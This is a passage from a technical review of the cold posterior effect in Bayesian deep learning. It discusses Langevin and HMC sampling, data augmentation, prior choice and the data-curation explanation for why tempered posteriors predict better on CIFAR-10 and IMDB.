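Here $h$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the friction, which makes old momentum fade. The gradient term moves the weights toward lower $U(\theta)$, and $R$ is Gaussian noise drawn afresh at each step. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the noise affects the weights. If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the procedure samples weights with probability density proportional to $\exp(-U(\theta)/T)$, which is the posterior at temperature $T$. With $T = 0$, a constant step size and no matrix $M$, the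 procedure is exactly SGD with momentum.

Two approximations can spoil the result. The gradient $\nabla \tilde U$ comes from a minibatch, 128 of the 50,000 training images in the main experiment, so it is right on average but noisy. The computer also moves in finite steps where the theory assumes continuous motion. Wenzel and colleagues use two techniques to limit the damage:

- Preconditioning adapts the motion to weights of different sensitivity through the matrix $M$. Gradients within one layer tend to have similar sizes, so each group of weights gets a single scale. The sampler estimates these scales from 32 minibatches and then holds them fixed for a full pass through the data, because changing them continuously would distort the sampling.
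- Cyclical step sizes start large, so that the weights travel quickly, and shrink to zero over a cycle of 50 passes. The sampler keeps one network at the end of each cycle, when the simulation is most accurate.

For the image network, a run made 1,500 passes through the data, discarded the first 150 and kept 27 networks to average. The SGD baseline made 200 passes.

### Images and film reviews

The main experiment used ResNet-20, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. At $T = 1$, the Bayesian average of 27 networks classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.22%, a difference of about 400 images.

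Accuracy and cross-entropy (the average log loss on the test set) both improved markedly once $T$ fell below 1/10. The improvement held down to $T = 0.0001$, where the ensemble beat the single SGD network it had trailed at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.0001$, the sampler's random noise is a hundredth as strong as at $T = 1$, so the sampler is close to ordinary training with a step size that rises and falls.

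The other experiment used a CNN-LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. At $T = 1$ its accuracy was 81.95% and its cross-entropy was 0.425 in natural logarithms. The best results came at temperatures between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. SGD overfitted badly on this task after ten passes, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any pass. This favours SGD in the comparison with the Bayes posterior but does not affect the comparison between temperatures.

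Cold posteriors also gave more reliable probabilities. They lowered the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. They also lowered the calibration error, which is the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. If the posterior at $T = 1$ had the correct width, sharpening should make both worse.

### Ten copies of every example

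At $T = 1/10$, 50,000 photographs count as 500,000 independent ones, and at $T = 0.0001$ they count as 500 million. In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, ten copies of the data make the posterior narrower by a factor of about three, even though the copies add no information. A Bayesian who believes the prior and the likelihood has no reason to sharpen the posterior this way.

Wenzel and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICML conference in 2020, took the effect as evidence of a fault that researchers might be able to find and fix. They tested possible explanations involving the sampling, the likelihood and the prior.

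### Was the sampler at fault?

For accurate Langevin dynamics, theory gives the average value of certain quantities, and a simulation that gets them wrong is faulty. Wenzel and colleagues used two of them, with $d$ the number of weights:

$$\hat T_K = \frac{m^{\top} M^{-1} m}{d}, \qquad\qquad \hat T_C = \frac{\theta^{\top} \nabla U(\theta)}{d}.$$

The kinetic temperature $\hat T_K$ and the configurational temperature $\hat T_C$ should both equal $T$ on average. The kinetic temperature measures how fast the weights are moving. Its exact distribution is known, so each layer has a range that should contain 99% of its readings. The configurational temperature depends on where the weights are. For example, if a single weight has energy $\theta^2/2$, the density $\exp(-\theta^2/2T)$ is a Gaussian with variance $T$, and $\theta\,\nabla U(\theta)$ is $\theta^2$, which averages $T$.

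The next table gives the results at $T = 1$ with each technique switched on or off.

| Network | Preconditioning | Cyclical steps | Kinetic readings in range | Mean configurational temperature | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% | 0.358 |
| ResNet-20 | No | Yes | 97.7% | 1.02 | 88.5% | 0.350 |
| ResNet-20 | Yes | No | 90.5% | 1.23 | 88.0% | 0.381 |
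| ResNet-20 | No | No | 67.6% | 1.7 | 86.9% | 0.507 |
| CNN-LSTM | Yes | Yes | 95.4% | 0.99 | 82.0% | 0.425 |
| CNN-LSTM | No | Yes | 76.1% | 1.01 | 51.3% | 0.693 |
| CNN-LSTM | Yes | No | 49% | 0.99 | 74.5% | 0.579 |
| CNN-LSTM | No | No | 38.4% | 1.01 | 50.0% | 0.698 |

With both techniques, the readings are close to their targets. For ResNet-20, the best simulation was less than two percentage points more accurate than the crudest, an improvement well short of the four-point gap to SGD. For the CNN-LSTM without either technique, the configurational temperature was almost perfect even though accuracy was no better than chance, and only the kinetic readings revealed the failure.

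Neither check shows whether the sampler has explored the whole posterior. A network's posterior has many separate regions of high probability, and a run that stays in one of them can still produce correct readings of both temperatures. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* raised a related complaint about the first version of the paper. Its author would have liked to see several independent runs and a test of whether they had mixed, meaning that they had come to cover the same regions. Without that, he could not tell whether the poor predictions came from the Bayes posterior itself or from the Langevin sampler. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argued in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that no method at the time covered such a posterior reasonably well, and that the details of the sampler may have affected some of the results.

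**Bias from finite steps.** Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes the bias of finite steps by checking each proposed move and rejecting some. The check takes too much computation for large networks, so Wenzel and colleagues compared HMC with their own sampler on a small artificial problem. They drew a small network from its prior, used it to give each of 100 random inputs one of three labels, and fitted networks with one to three layers of ten units each. Because the data came from the model's own prior and likelihood, $T = 1$ should predict best, so a cold-posterior effect would have suggested a problem with the sampler.

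Both samplers did best at $T = 1$ for every depth, so there was no cold posterior effect. According to the blog post, the first version of this comparison showed an obvious discrepancy between the samplers. In a later version, Wenzel and colleagues report close agreement, with divergences between the two sets of predictions of about 0.001 or less. Five independent HMC runs also agreed at temperatures from 0.05 to 1. At lower temperatures the deeper networks became hard to sample even with HMC, and in the worst case 2,500 draws carried about as much information as 189 independent ones.

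The experiment shows that the stochastic-gradient sampler does not by itself produce a cold-posterior effect. But Matt Graham points out in his review notes on the paper that it is unclear whether a result for one small model on synthetic data carries over to realistic settings. The synthetic labels also came from a two-layer network, so the guarantee that $T = 1$ is best did not strictly cover the fits with one or three layers.

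If noisy minibatch gradients caused the problem, larger batches should shrink it. Wenzel and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images, and the best temperature stayed below 1 each time. The CNN-LSTM gave the same result. For both models, the smallest batches, which have the noisiest gradients, gave the best cross-entropy. This is good evidence that minibatch noise alone isn't the cause, although even a batch of 256 is only half a percent of the CIFAR-10 training set.

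Networks sampled at $T = 1$ differ a lot, so an average over 27 of them might be a poor estimate of the full posterior predictive. Wilson and Izmailov give the example of a zero-mean Gaussian in ten million dimensions. The average of ten draws lies about 1,000 units from the true mean, but at $T = 1/100$ it lies only about 100 units away. A cold sample can therefore estimate the average at $T = 1$ better than a sample drawn at $T = 1$.

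Wenzel and colleagues dealt with this possibility by extrapolation. The expected cross-entropy of an ensemble of $S$ networks follows a known pattern,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(S)] = C(\infty) + \frac{a_1}{S} + \frac{a_2}{S^2} + \cdots,$$

so they could fit the first terms to the ensembles they had and read off $C(\infty)$, the score of an infinitely large one. For ResNet-20 at $T = 1$ it was 0.341, against 0.358 for the actual ensemble. More networks would help a little, but not enough to catch up with the cold posteriors. The argument rules out a shortage of samples as the explanation, as long as a longer run would go on producing networks of the same sort. It says nothing about regions the sampler never reaches.

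**Lost benefits of initialization.** SGD may work well partly because it stays near carefully chosen starting weights. A sampler that runs for a long time could move far from them and lose this advantage. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-20 with SGD, running the sampler from that solution for 500 passes through the training data, and then switching back to SGD. The network regained its original accuracy and cross-entropy, so SGD could recover from wherever the sampler had moved the weights. This test is weaker than the batch-size experiment because the same result would appear if the sampler had never moved far from the SGD solution.

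### Augmentation and batch normalization

Wenzel and colleagues doubted that the likelihood caused the effect, because SGD works well with the same likelihood. But the formula they wrote down did not exactly match the one used for ResNet-20. Its training flipped and cropped the images at random, a form of data augmentation. It also used batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using their average and spread over the current batch. This makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so the product of independent factors in Bayes' rule no longer describes the calculation.

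For data augmentation, Wenzel and colleagues worked out what the sampler computes instead. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.4 for its mirror image. A proper likelihood that treats the flip as random would use the average, 0.65. Training uses one version at a time and in effect averages the logarithms, which gives the geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. By Jensen's inequality the geometric mean is never larger than the average, so they call the resulting distribution a Jensen posterior. They prove that it is also an ordinary posterior under some other prior, but admit that this result is in a sense vacuous, since a suitable change of prior can produce any posterior.

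They then trained ResNet-20 without augmentation and with a form of normalization that does not depend on the batch. The best accuracy was 87.8%, at $T = 0.0193$, compared with 87.1% at $T = 1$. The difference is small, but larger than the random variation between runs. The cross-entropies at the two temperatures were practically the same (0.393 and 0.392).

Wenzel and colleagues called this outcome slightly inconclusive. They decided against the hypothesis mainly because the CNN-LSTM had used neither data augmentation nor batch normalization and still did best when cold. The case against it is weaker for ResNet-20. Removing both techniques lowered the Bayes posterior's accuracy by about one percentage point and the cold posterior's by more than four, which eliminated most of the advantage of cooling. Because the experiment removed both at once, it can't show which of them mattered. *What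 Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used a more exact sampler and concluded that the effect is largely an artifact of data augmentation.

### A prior that favours the same few classes

Wenzel and colleagues examined what a Gaussian prior on the weights implies about images by drawing ResNet-20 networks from it and looking at their predictions on the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. The favoured classes differed between draws, so the average prediction over 100 draws was close to uniform across classes. The prior therefore puts most of its probability on networks that assign nearly all images to a few classes, which contradicts what is known about the dataset.

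A bad prior should do the most harm when there are few data. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by reducing the training set, and the two networks behaved differently. The CNN-LSTM at $T = 1$ deteriorated faster than the version trained with SGD, as one would expect from a harmful prior. ResNet-20 at $T = 1$ deteriorated gradually, while the cross-entropy of the SGD version became much worse. The researchers also trained simple fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider. This fits the idea that the prior's influence grows with the number of weights, though other properties of a network also change with its size.

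They also tried to repair the prior with He scaling, an initialization rule that gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. Draws from this prior still favoured the same classes for every image, the cold-posterior effect remained, and overall performance dropped. Shrinking the prior on the bias terms (constants added to the network's internal signals) almost to zero did not stop the draws from favouring a few classes either. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that the prior was implicated, perhaps along with other causes, and that a simple change of scale would not fix it.

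Wilson and Izmailov disagreed. They reproduced the lopsided draws with a prior variance of 10 and attributed them only to the scale of the weights. Large weights produce large class scores, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then assigns nearly all the probability to the top class. With a prior standard deviation of about 0.24, which matches a common regularization setting, the draws spread their probability over many classes. They added that data can easily overcome the bias towards one class. In their experiments, the predictions adapted quickly once the network had seen some data, even with a prior variance of 10.

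Wilson and Izmailov showed that a Gaussian prior can produce sensible-looking functions, which weakens the evidence from the draws. They did not rerun the temperature experiments, so their results do not show that the cold-posterior effect goes away under such a prior. A commenter on the blog post thought the weak point was using a single fixed scale for all layers, and suggested testing priors whose scales the data can adjust, as in Neal's work of the 1990s.

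In his notes, Graham points out a problem with the design of all these experiments: a cold posterior also narrows the prior, so a good result at a low temperature might come mostly from the narrower prior rather than the extra copies of the data. He suggested giving the prior and the likelihood separate temperatures. He suspected that the prior had the main effect because raising the two-class likelihood to a power hardly changes the shape of its curve and mostly shifts it sideways. But the shift is large. At $T = 1$, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 50% contributes a factor of 0.5 to the likelihood. At $T = 1/10$, it must give the correct label about 93% to contribute the same factor, because $0.93^{10}$ is about 0.5. A cold likelihood therefore favors much more confidence on the training data, and the experiments could not separate this effect from that of the prior.

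### Can another likelihood make a cold posterior ordinary?

Wilson and Izmailov also rejected the premise that a cold posterior is a problem. They argued that every realistic model is misspecified, so it would be very surprising if $T = 1$ were the best setting. They thought typical priors for neural networks spread too much probability over functions unlike any real dataset, and that tempering can compensate. To defend counting the data more than once, they pointed to empirical Bayes, a widely accepted method that uses the same data to choose the prior and then to update it.

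The argument explains why the best temperature might differ from 1, but it is less useful for predicting the direction or size of the difference. SafeBayes needed temperatures above 1 when the noise assumption was wrong, while ResNet-20 needed one below 1/10. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) later showed that misspecification leads to a cold-posterior effect only if the posterior at $T = 1$ underfits.

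Wilson and Izmailov also argued more formally that tempering is just ordinary Bayesian updating with a different likelihood. Applying Bayes' rule at $T = 1$ to a new model with likelihood $p(y \mid x, \theta)^{1/T}$ gives the tempered posterior of the old model. They noted that the two models make different predictions for a new observation even though their posteriors coincide.

In an appendix to the later version of their paper, Wenzel and colleagues replied that this skips a step. A likelihood has to be a probability distribution over labels, and the powers of probabilities do not generally add up to 1. The correct version is

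$$p_T(y \mid x, \theta) = \frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, \theta)^{1/T}},$$

and the sum in the denominator depends on the weights. Suppose network A gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.9 and network B gives it 0.5. At $T = 1$ this example favours A by 1.8 to 1. Squaring the probabilities, as tempering at $T = 1/2$ does, raises the ratio to $0.81/0.25$, or 3.24 to 1. If each network's squares are first divided by their sum, A's probability becomes $0.81/0.82 = 0.988$ and B's stays at 0.5, so the ratio is only 1.98 to 1. The new model is a valid one, but its posterior is not the tempered posterior.

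In regression with Gaussian noise the objection does not apply. Raising the likelihood to a power only rescales the Gaussian's variance, and its normalizing constant does not depend on its mean. Tempering the likelihood at $T = 1/10$ is then the same as assuming a tenth of the noise variance, and Wilson and Izmailov's example was a regression. Adlam and colleagues similarly found that in Gaussian process regression every positive temperature corresponds to a valid posterior under a changed prior, and that choosing the temperature is directly analogous to empirical Bayes. They found no such direct equivalence in classification. Both of Wenzel and colleagues' experiments were classification tasks, so Wenzel and colleagues were right on the narrow mathematical point.

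They did find one way to make the original claim work for classification. When $T$ is below 1, the powers add up to less than 1, and the missing probability can go to an extra outcome. In the example at $T = 1/2$, network A would give 0.81 to the correct label, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.18 to the extra outcome. These add up to 1, so nothing needs rescaling, and Bayes' rule gives exactly the posterior with the tempered likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues called this "entirely non-Bayesian", because it gives probability to an event that the modeller knows can't happen. Kapoor and colleagues later avoided the problem with a properly defined likelihood that has an explicit setting for label noise. It performed as well as tempering or better, without any change of temperature.

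Aitchison plausibly proposed in 2020 that the impossible outcome represents disagreement between labellers, which does occur but is missing from classification datasets because their creators discard the images on which labellers disagree. If two people label an image independently, each choosing the first label with probability 0.9, they both choose it 81% of the time, both choose the other label 1% of the time and disagree 18% of the time.

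## 2020 and 2021: curated labels as the explanation

The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that including a doubtful image was worse than leaving out a good one. Alex Krizhevsky, who compiled the dataset, then checked every label himself. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, several online workers had to agree on an image's class before it was included. Aitchison argued in 2020 that this selection makes each label stronger evidence than the standard likelihood assumes, because the likelihood treats a label that several people agreed on as one person's judgement.

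### Labellers who must agree

Aitchison's model starts with a random image $x$. $S$ people label it independently, and anyone who finds it ambiguous picks a label at random. The image enters the dataset only if all $S$ people choose the same label. The network describes a single labeller, so $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability that one person picks $y$. Because the labellers choose independently, their probabilities multiply:

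$$p(\text{all } S \text{ choose } y \mid x, \theta) = \prod_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta) = p(y \mid x, \theta)^{S}.$$

Putting one such factor into Bayes' rule for every image in the dataset gives

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)^{S}.$$

This is a tempered likelihood with $1/T = S$. With ten labellers per image, the temperature is 1/10.

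Suppose a single labeller calls a photograph a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. Three independent labellers all say "cat" with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and all say "dog" with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. They agree 37% of the time, and when they do, the label is "cat" with probability $0.343/0.370 = 0.927$. The other 63% of the time, the curators discard the photograph. The table repeats the calculation for clearer and less clear images.

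| One labeller says cat | All three say cat | All three say dog | They disagree | Cat, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.027 | 0.630 | 0.927 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.270 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.000001 | 0.030 | 0.999999 |

Curation therefore removes noise by throwing out most of the ambiguous images and making the labels of those that remain more consistent. For photographs like the one in the 0.7 row, 30% of single labels would be "dog", but only about 7% of the labels that survive curation would be.

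### The evidence in the agreement itself

Aitchison shows that the likelihood in this model should use 0.343, the probability that all the labellers choose the label, because their agreement is also part of the data. Dividing by the probability of agreement would give 0.927, the probability of the label given that the labellers agreed. The posterior would then no longer be the tempered one, and the objection by Wenzel and colleagues would apply again.

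If three labellers agree on "cat", the cubed probabilities favour a network that gives "cat" 0.99 over one that gives it 0.7 by $0.970/0.343$, or about 2.8 to 1. The probabilities of "cat" given that the labellers agree favour it by only 1.08 to 1. Nearly all the evidence comes from the agreement itself, which has a probability of 97% under the more confident network and 37% under the other.

The formal argument treats the image as an observation, like the label, because whether the image is seen depends on how the labellers behave. The joint probability of seeing image $x$ with label $y$ is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x, \theta)^S$. The factor $p(x)$ does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the posterior and leaves only $p(y \mid x, \theta)^S$.

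An unlabelled image from a curated dataset should then still be informative about the network's weights. In the standard model it isn't, because some label was bound to occur. Under curation, the image's presence in the dataset means that one label was probably obvious, so the boundary between classes is unlikely to pass nearby. Ganev and Aitchison (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation*, used this to explain why some methods learn from unlabelled images by making the network more confident about them. They found that such methods helped much more on curated galaxy images than on a matched uncurated set, which supports the curation model with evidence that doesn't involve temperature.

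### What happens to the discarded images

A full Bayesian treatment also has to account for the images that the curators threw away. If someone had kept them, each would contribute the probability of disagreement,

$$1 - \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, \theta)^{S}.$$

In the example, the probability that a photograph is discarded is 0.63 under the 0.7 network and 0.03 under the 0.99 network, so a discarded photograph favours the 0.7 network by 21 to 1. Discarded images therefore count heavily against networks that are confident about everything.

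Usually the images are gone. The correct factor for each one is then the average of this expression over the whole pool from which the curators drew:

$$\int p(x)\Big(1 - \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, \theta)^{S}\Big)\,dx.$$

Nobody knows the distribution $p(x)$ of that pool, so the integral can't be computed. A tempered likelihood leaves these factors out, so it includes only the evidence for confidence from the images that were kept, without the evidence for uncertainty from the discarded ones.

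Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, tried putting the missing factors back. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with $S = 10$, using small ImageNet photographs as stand-ins for the rejected images. Given a random CIFAR-10 image and a random photograph of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, the network was more uncertain about the house numbers about 97% of the time. The figure was 90% for an ordinary Bayesian network trained without the stand-ins and 93% for a non-Bayesian method trained with them. This shows that a network can learn useful uncertainty estimates from images on which people would disagree, but not that curation causes the cold-posterior effect, because the stand-ins are not the images that Krizhevsky's students rejected.

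The standard set-up also differs from the full model at test time. If the curators selected the test images in the same way, the correct forecast for the example photograph is 0.927, but an ordinary network trained in this way predicts 0.7. For a photograph from outside the dataset, labelled by one person, 0.7 is correct. Because of these two mismatches, Aitchison expected the best temperature to be only roughly $1/S$.

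### Simulated labellers

Aitchison first tested the theory by adding curation to the Gaussian process simulations in which $T = 1$ had been best. The best temperature was still 1 when both training and testing used the full model, including the discarded inputs. It stayed near 1 when training ignored those inputs but the test included them. It fell only when both training and testing left them out, as image benchmarks do. In that case it roughly followed $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of labellers.

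A neural network with 30 hidden units showed the same pattern. It was trained on 100 examples labelled by a network of the same kind. Averaged over 500 simulated datasets, the best temperature was 1 with a single labeller and fell as the number of labellers grew. The curves also flattened, which made the exact optimum hard to locate.

In these simulations, the cold-posterior effect depends on curating the test set. A low temperature helps because every test example has a clear label, and this advantage may not carry over to the ambiguous images the network would be given in use.

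### Galaxies, fifty labels and wrong labels

For real data, Aitchison used Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which about 50 volunteers classified the shape of each galaxy. The astronomers had selected galaxies by criteria such as brightness, not by whether people agreed about them, so Aitchison could build two datasets of 12,500 images each. One was a random sample, and the other contained the galaxies on which the volunteers agreed most, with the balance of classes preserved. Each dataset had 2,500 training images and 10,000 test images.

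Lowering the temperature improved both the log loss and the error rate by a factor of about three on the curated galaxies, compared with only about 20% on the random sample. Both training sets were the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. But the curated galaxies are also easier to classify, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the larger improvement came from requiring agreement or just from having clearer images.

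Another experiment used CIFAR-10H, which adds labels from about 50 people to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Everyone agreed on almost half the images, and more than three-quarters had at most two dissenters. Aitchison thought this agreement suggested an effective $S$ of perhaps more than ten in the original curation, which would be enough to explain a best temperature below 1/10.

The theory implies that tempering is unnecessary when the full set of labels is available. Aitchison therefore trained on these 10,000 images and tested on the 50,000 normally used for training. A low temperature helped a great deal when training used the single official label per image, but only slightly when it used all the labels.

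Fifty labels make the likelihood about fifty times stronger, which is nearly the same as setting $T$ to 1/50. Aitchison acknowledged this and replied that a Bayesian should use all the data, including every label. That is a fair defence of the model, but the experiment would probably have given the same result if a stronger likelihood had helped for a reason unrelated to curation, such as a bad prior.

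The last test instead replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with wrong ones. As the share of wrong labels grew, the benefit of a low temperature shrank and then reversed, and the best results came near $T = 1$. Aitchison took this as evidence against a faulty prior as the cause, because label noise should have little effect on a problem with the prior over the weights. But I would expect some of this reversal under any explanation, since a sharper posterior fits the training labels more closely, including the wrong ones.

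### Models that expect too much noise

In the same year, Adlam and colleagues made a broader argument that doesn't depend on how the labels became reliable. They asked how likely two people are to label the same image differently. This hardly ever happens with handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard benchmark, so someone who hears that an image is labeled "7" can be very confident that it shows a seven without looking at it.

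A model's prior also implies how often two labels for the same input would differ. Adlam and colleagues took two classes and gave each an independent Gaussian score with variance 1,000 before the softmax. Two labels for the same input then differ 2% of the time at $T = 1$ and about 0.4% of the time at $T = 0.01$. With a variance of 1, they would differ more than a third of the time at $T = 1$. Under a prior like that, a single label is weak evidence, so the posterior only weakly favors fitting it closely.

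If the labels contained no noise, every function in the posterior would have to fit the training data exactly. Adlam and colleagues observe that ensembles of ordinarily trained networks often do this, while Bayesian networks with standard priors don't. They suggest this may be why the ensembles often give better uncertainty estimates on datasets with reliable labels. Kapoor and colleagues later agreed that CIFAR has essentially no label noise.

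Adlam and colleagues tested whether the effect requires a finite network by using the Gaussian process that a network with two hidden layers becomes as its layers grow infinitely wide. They trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and sampled from the posterior with a method that needs no minibatch gradients. Temperatures below 1 again improved the log loss and accuracy on 10,000 test images.

### An exact case in regression

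In Gaussian process regression, tempering can correct a wrong noise level exactly, because it only rescales the variance of the Gaussian likelihood. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ changes its exponent from $-(y - f)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to $-(y - f)^2/(2T\sigma^2)$, where $y$ is the observed value, $f$ is the value of the unknown function and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise variance. If the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 0.1, raising the likelihood to the power 10 ($T = 0.1$) gives the same posterior over functions as the correct noise level.

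A numerical example with one data point shows this. Suppose the prior for $f$ at some input is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe $y = 1$ there. The last column gives the variance of the forecast for another observation at the same input.

| Model | Mean of $f$ | Variance of $f$ | Variance of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct noise variance 0.1, $T = 1$ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
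| Assumed noise variance 1, $T = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Assumed noise variance 1, likelihood to the power 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Assumed noise variance 1, everything at $T = 1/10$ | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

With the wrong noise level, the model treats half of the observation as noise, so its mean for $f$ moves only halfway towards the observed value. Raising the likelihood to the tenth power corrects both the mean and the variance of $f$. The forecast is still much too wide, because the model still adds noise of variance 1 to every new observation. Wilson and Izmailov noted this difference in predictions. The modeller has to reset the predictive noise variance to 0.1 separately, which reduces the forecast variance to 0.19. The corresponding correction in the cat example is to replace 0.7 with 0.927 for curated test images.

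In the bottom row, the temperature applies to the prior, the likelihood and the predictive noise together, as in the version Adlam and colleagues analysed. This multiplies every variance by $T$ but does not change the mean. The forecast has a more realistic width, but its centre is still 0.50 instead of 0.91, and the stated uncertainty about $f$ is now too small for an error that large. Cooling the whole posterior can therefore improve the log loss without correcting the model's estimate of $f$.

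### What follows if the likelihood is at fault

On both accounts, Bayes' rule works as it should, but the likelihood misrepresents the labels. Sharpening partly corrects for this by giving each label more weight. If ten people agreed on every image, a posterior at $T = 1/10$ doesn't overcount the data, because the data contain ten judgements per image. The correction is only partial because it leaves out the discarded images and doesn't correct the predictions.

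Aitchison differs from Adlam and colleagues on how far this justifies a cold posterior. Aitchison derives the tempered likelihood from an explicit account of how the data arose. Adlam and colleagues claim only that a low temperature often reflects a modeller's real beliefs better, even in classification, where it need not match any exact inference procedure. This weaker claim is easier to defend because it requires only that the labels be reliable. Noci and colleagues point out that the papers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, don't report how many people labelled each image or whether all of them had to agree. Nobody can therefore compare the best temperature on these datasets with a known value of $S$.

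Researchers can test the curation model without knowing $S$ by training on a random tenth of a curated dataset. The same number of people still had to agree on each remaining image, so the best temperature should stay the same. If a bad prior causes the cold posterior effect, the best temperature should fall, because the prior has more influence when there are fewer data. Noci and colleagues set out these two predictions in 2021 and found that the best temperature changed with dataset size on SVHN.

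Aitchison never claimed that curation was the only cause. The random sample of galaxies still showed some cold-posterior effect, and Aitchison named model misspecification and sampler errors as other possible causes, whose contributions would vary with the dataset and the method. The prediction was therefore that the effect would be weaker on uncurated data, not that it would disappear. Aitchison also warned that needing very low temperatures may indicate a problem with the prior or the sampling that tempering would only hide.

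Both experiments also used data augmentation, so neither measured the effect of curation alone. The galaxy networks trained on randomly rotated images, and Noci and colleagues found from the published code that the CIFAR-10H experiment used augmentation. *Position* (2026), which argues for wider use of sampling in Bayesian deep learning, attributes much of the cold-posterior effect to interactions with data augmentation and to the choice of likelihood in classification.

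## 2021 and 2022: data augmentation as the explanation

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Pavel Izmailov and three colleagues at New York University and Google sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), without data augmentation. They wanted to see what the Bayes posterior predicts when inaccurate sampling is no longer a likely explanation for the results, so they ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips, with far more computation than anyone would use for a working system.

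Like Langevin dynamics, HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle, but without friction or random knocks along the way. Each round draws a random momentum $m$, lets the particle roll a long way through the energy landscape $U(\theta)$, and proposes the place where it stops as the next sample. In a perfect simulation the total energy $H = U(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$ would stay constant. A computer moves in small steps, so the energy drifts, and the sampler accepts the proposal with probability

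$$\min\{1,\; \exp(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}})\}.$$

If the energy has risen by 0.1, the sampler accepts the new weights about 90% of the time, and if it has risen by 3, about 5%. After a rejection, it keeps the old weights. In the long run, this accept-or-reject step removes the bias caused by finite steps, provided that every gradient uses the whole training set and not a minibatch.

The image network was again ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with a form of normalization that doesn't depend on the batch. Each proposal took about an hour of computing and 70,248 steps, each requiring a pass through the training images. Three independent runs kept 240 networks each. The runs made over 60 million passes in total, compared with 500 for an ordinary network trained with SGD.

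Critics of the 2020 experiments had asked whether independent runs would cover the same regions. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between runs with the variation within each run. By a standard criterion, the runs matched on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% for the IMDB film reviews. Some weights still differed greatly between runs, so the sampler had not explored the whole space of weights. But for most test inputs, one long run gave nearly the same spread of predictions as several.

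### Good predictions at T = 1

At $T = 1$, the average of the 720 image networks sampled by HMC classified 90.7% of the test images correctly. A deep ensemble, which averages networks trained separately from different random starting weights, reached 90.5% with 50 networks. The ensemble had the better cross-entropy, 0.293 against 0.306. Both clearly beat a single SGD network. HMC used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, because the data had to divide evenly among the chips.

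All these networks were trained without data augmentation. The single SGD network in the 2020 experiments was trained with it and reached 92.22% accuracy. Dropping augmentation therefore lowers accuracy, even if it makes the Bayesian calculation cleaner.

For the film reviews, the team also ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log loss were best at $T = 1$, while calibration was slightly better at 0.3. They didn't repeat this sweep for images. The evidence there comes from a rerun of Wenzel and colleagues' own code, with augmentation and batch normalization switched on or off separately:

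| Batch normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| No | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Yes | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| No | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points with augmentation but made both measures worse without it. Batch normalization changed the scores but never the direction of the effect. This settles which technique was responsible, a question the 2020 experiment left open because it removed both together. However, each setting had only one run and two temperatures, and the rerun doesn't rule out the small accuracy gain that Wenzel and colleagues had found without either technique at a temperature of about 0.02.

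Data augmentation can't explain the cold posterior effect that the text model showed in 2020, because that model was trained without it. But the same code now gave the model an accuracy of 85.5% at $T = 1$, more than three percentage points above the 2020 result.

### Where the well-sampled posterior fails

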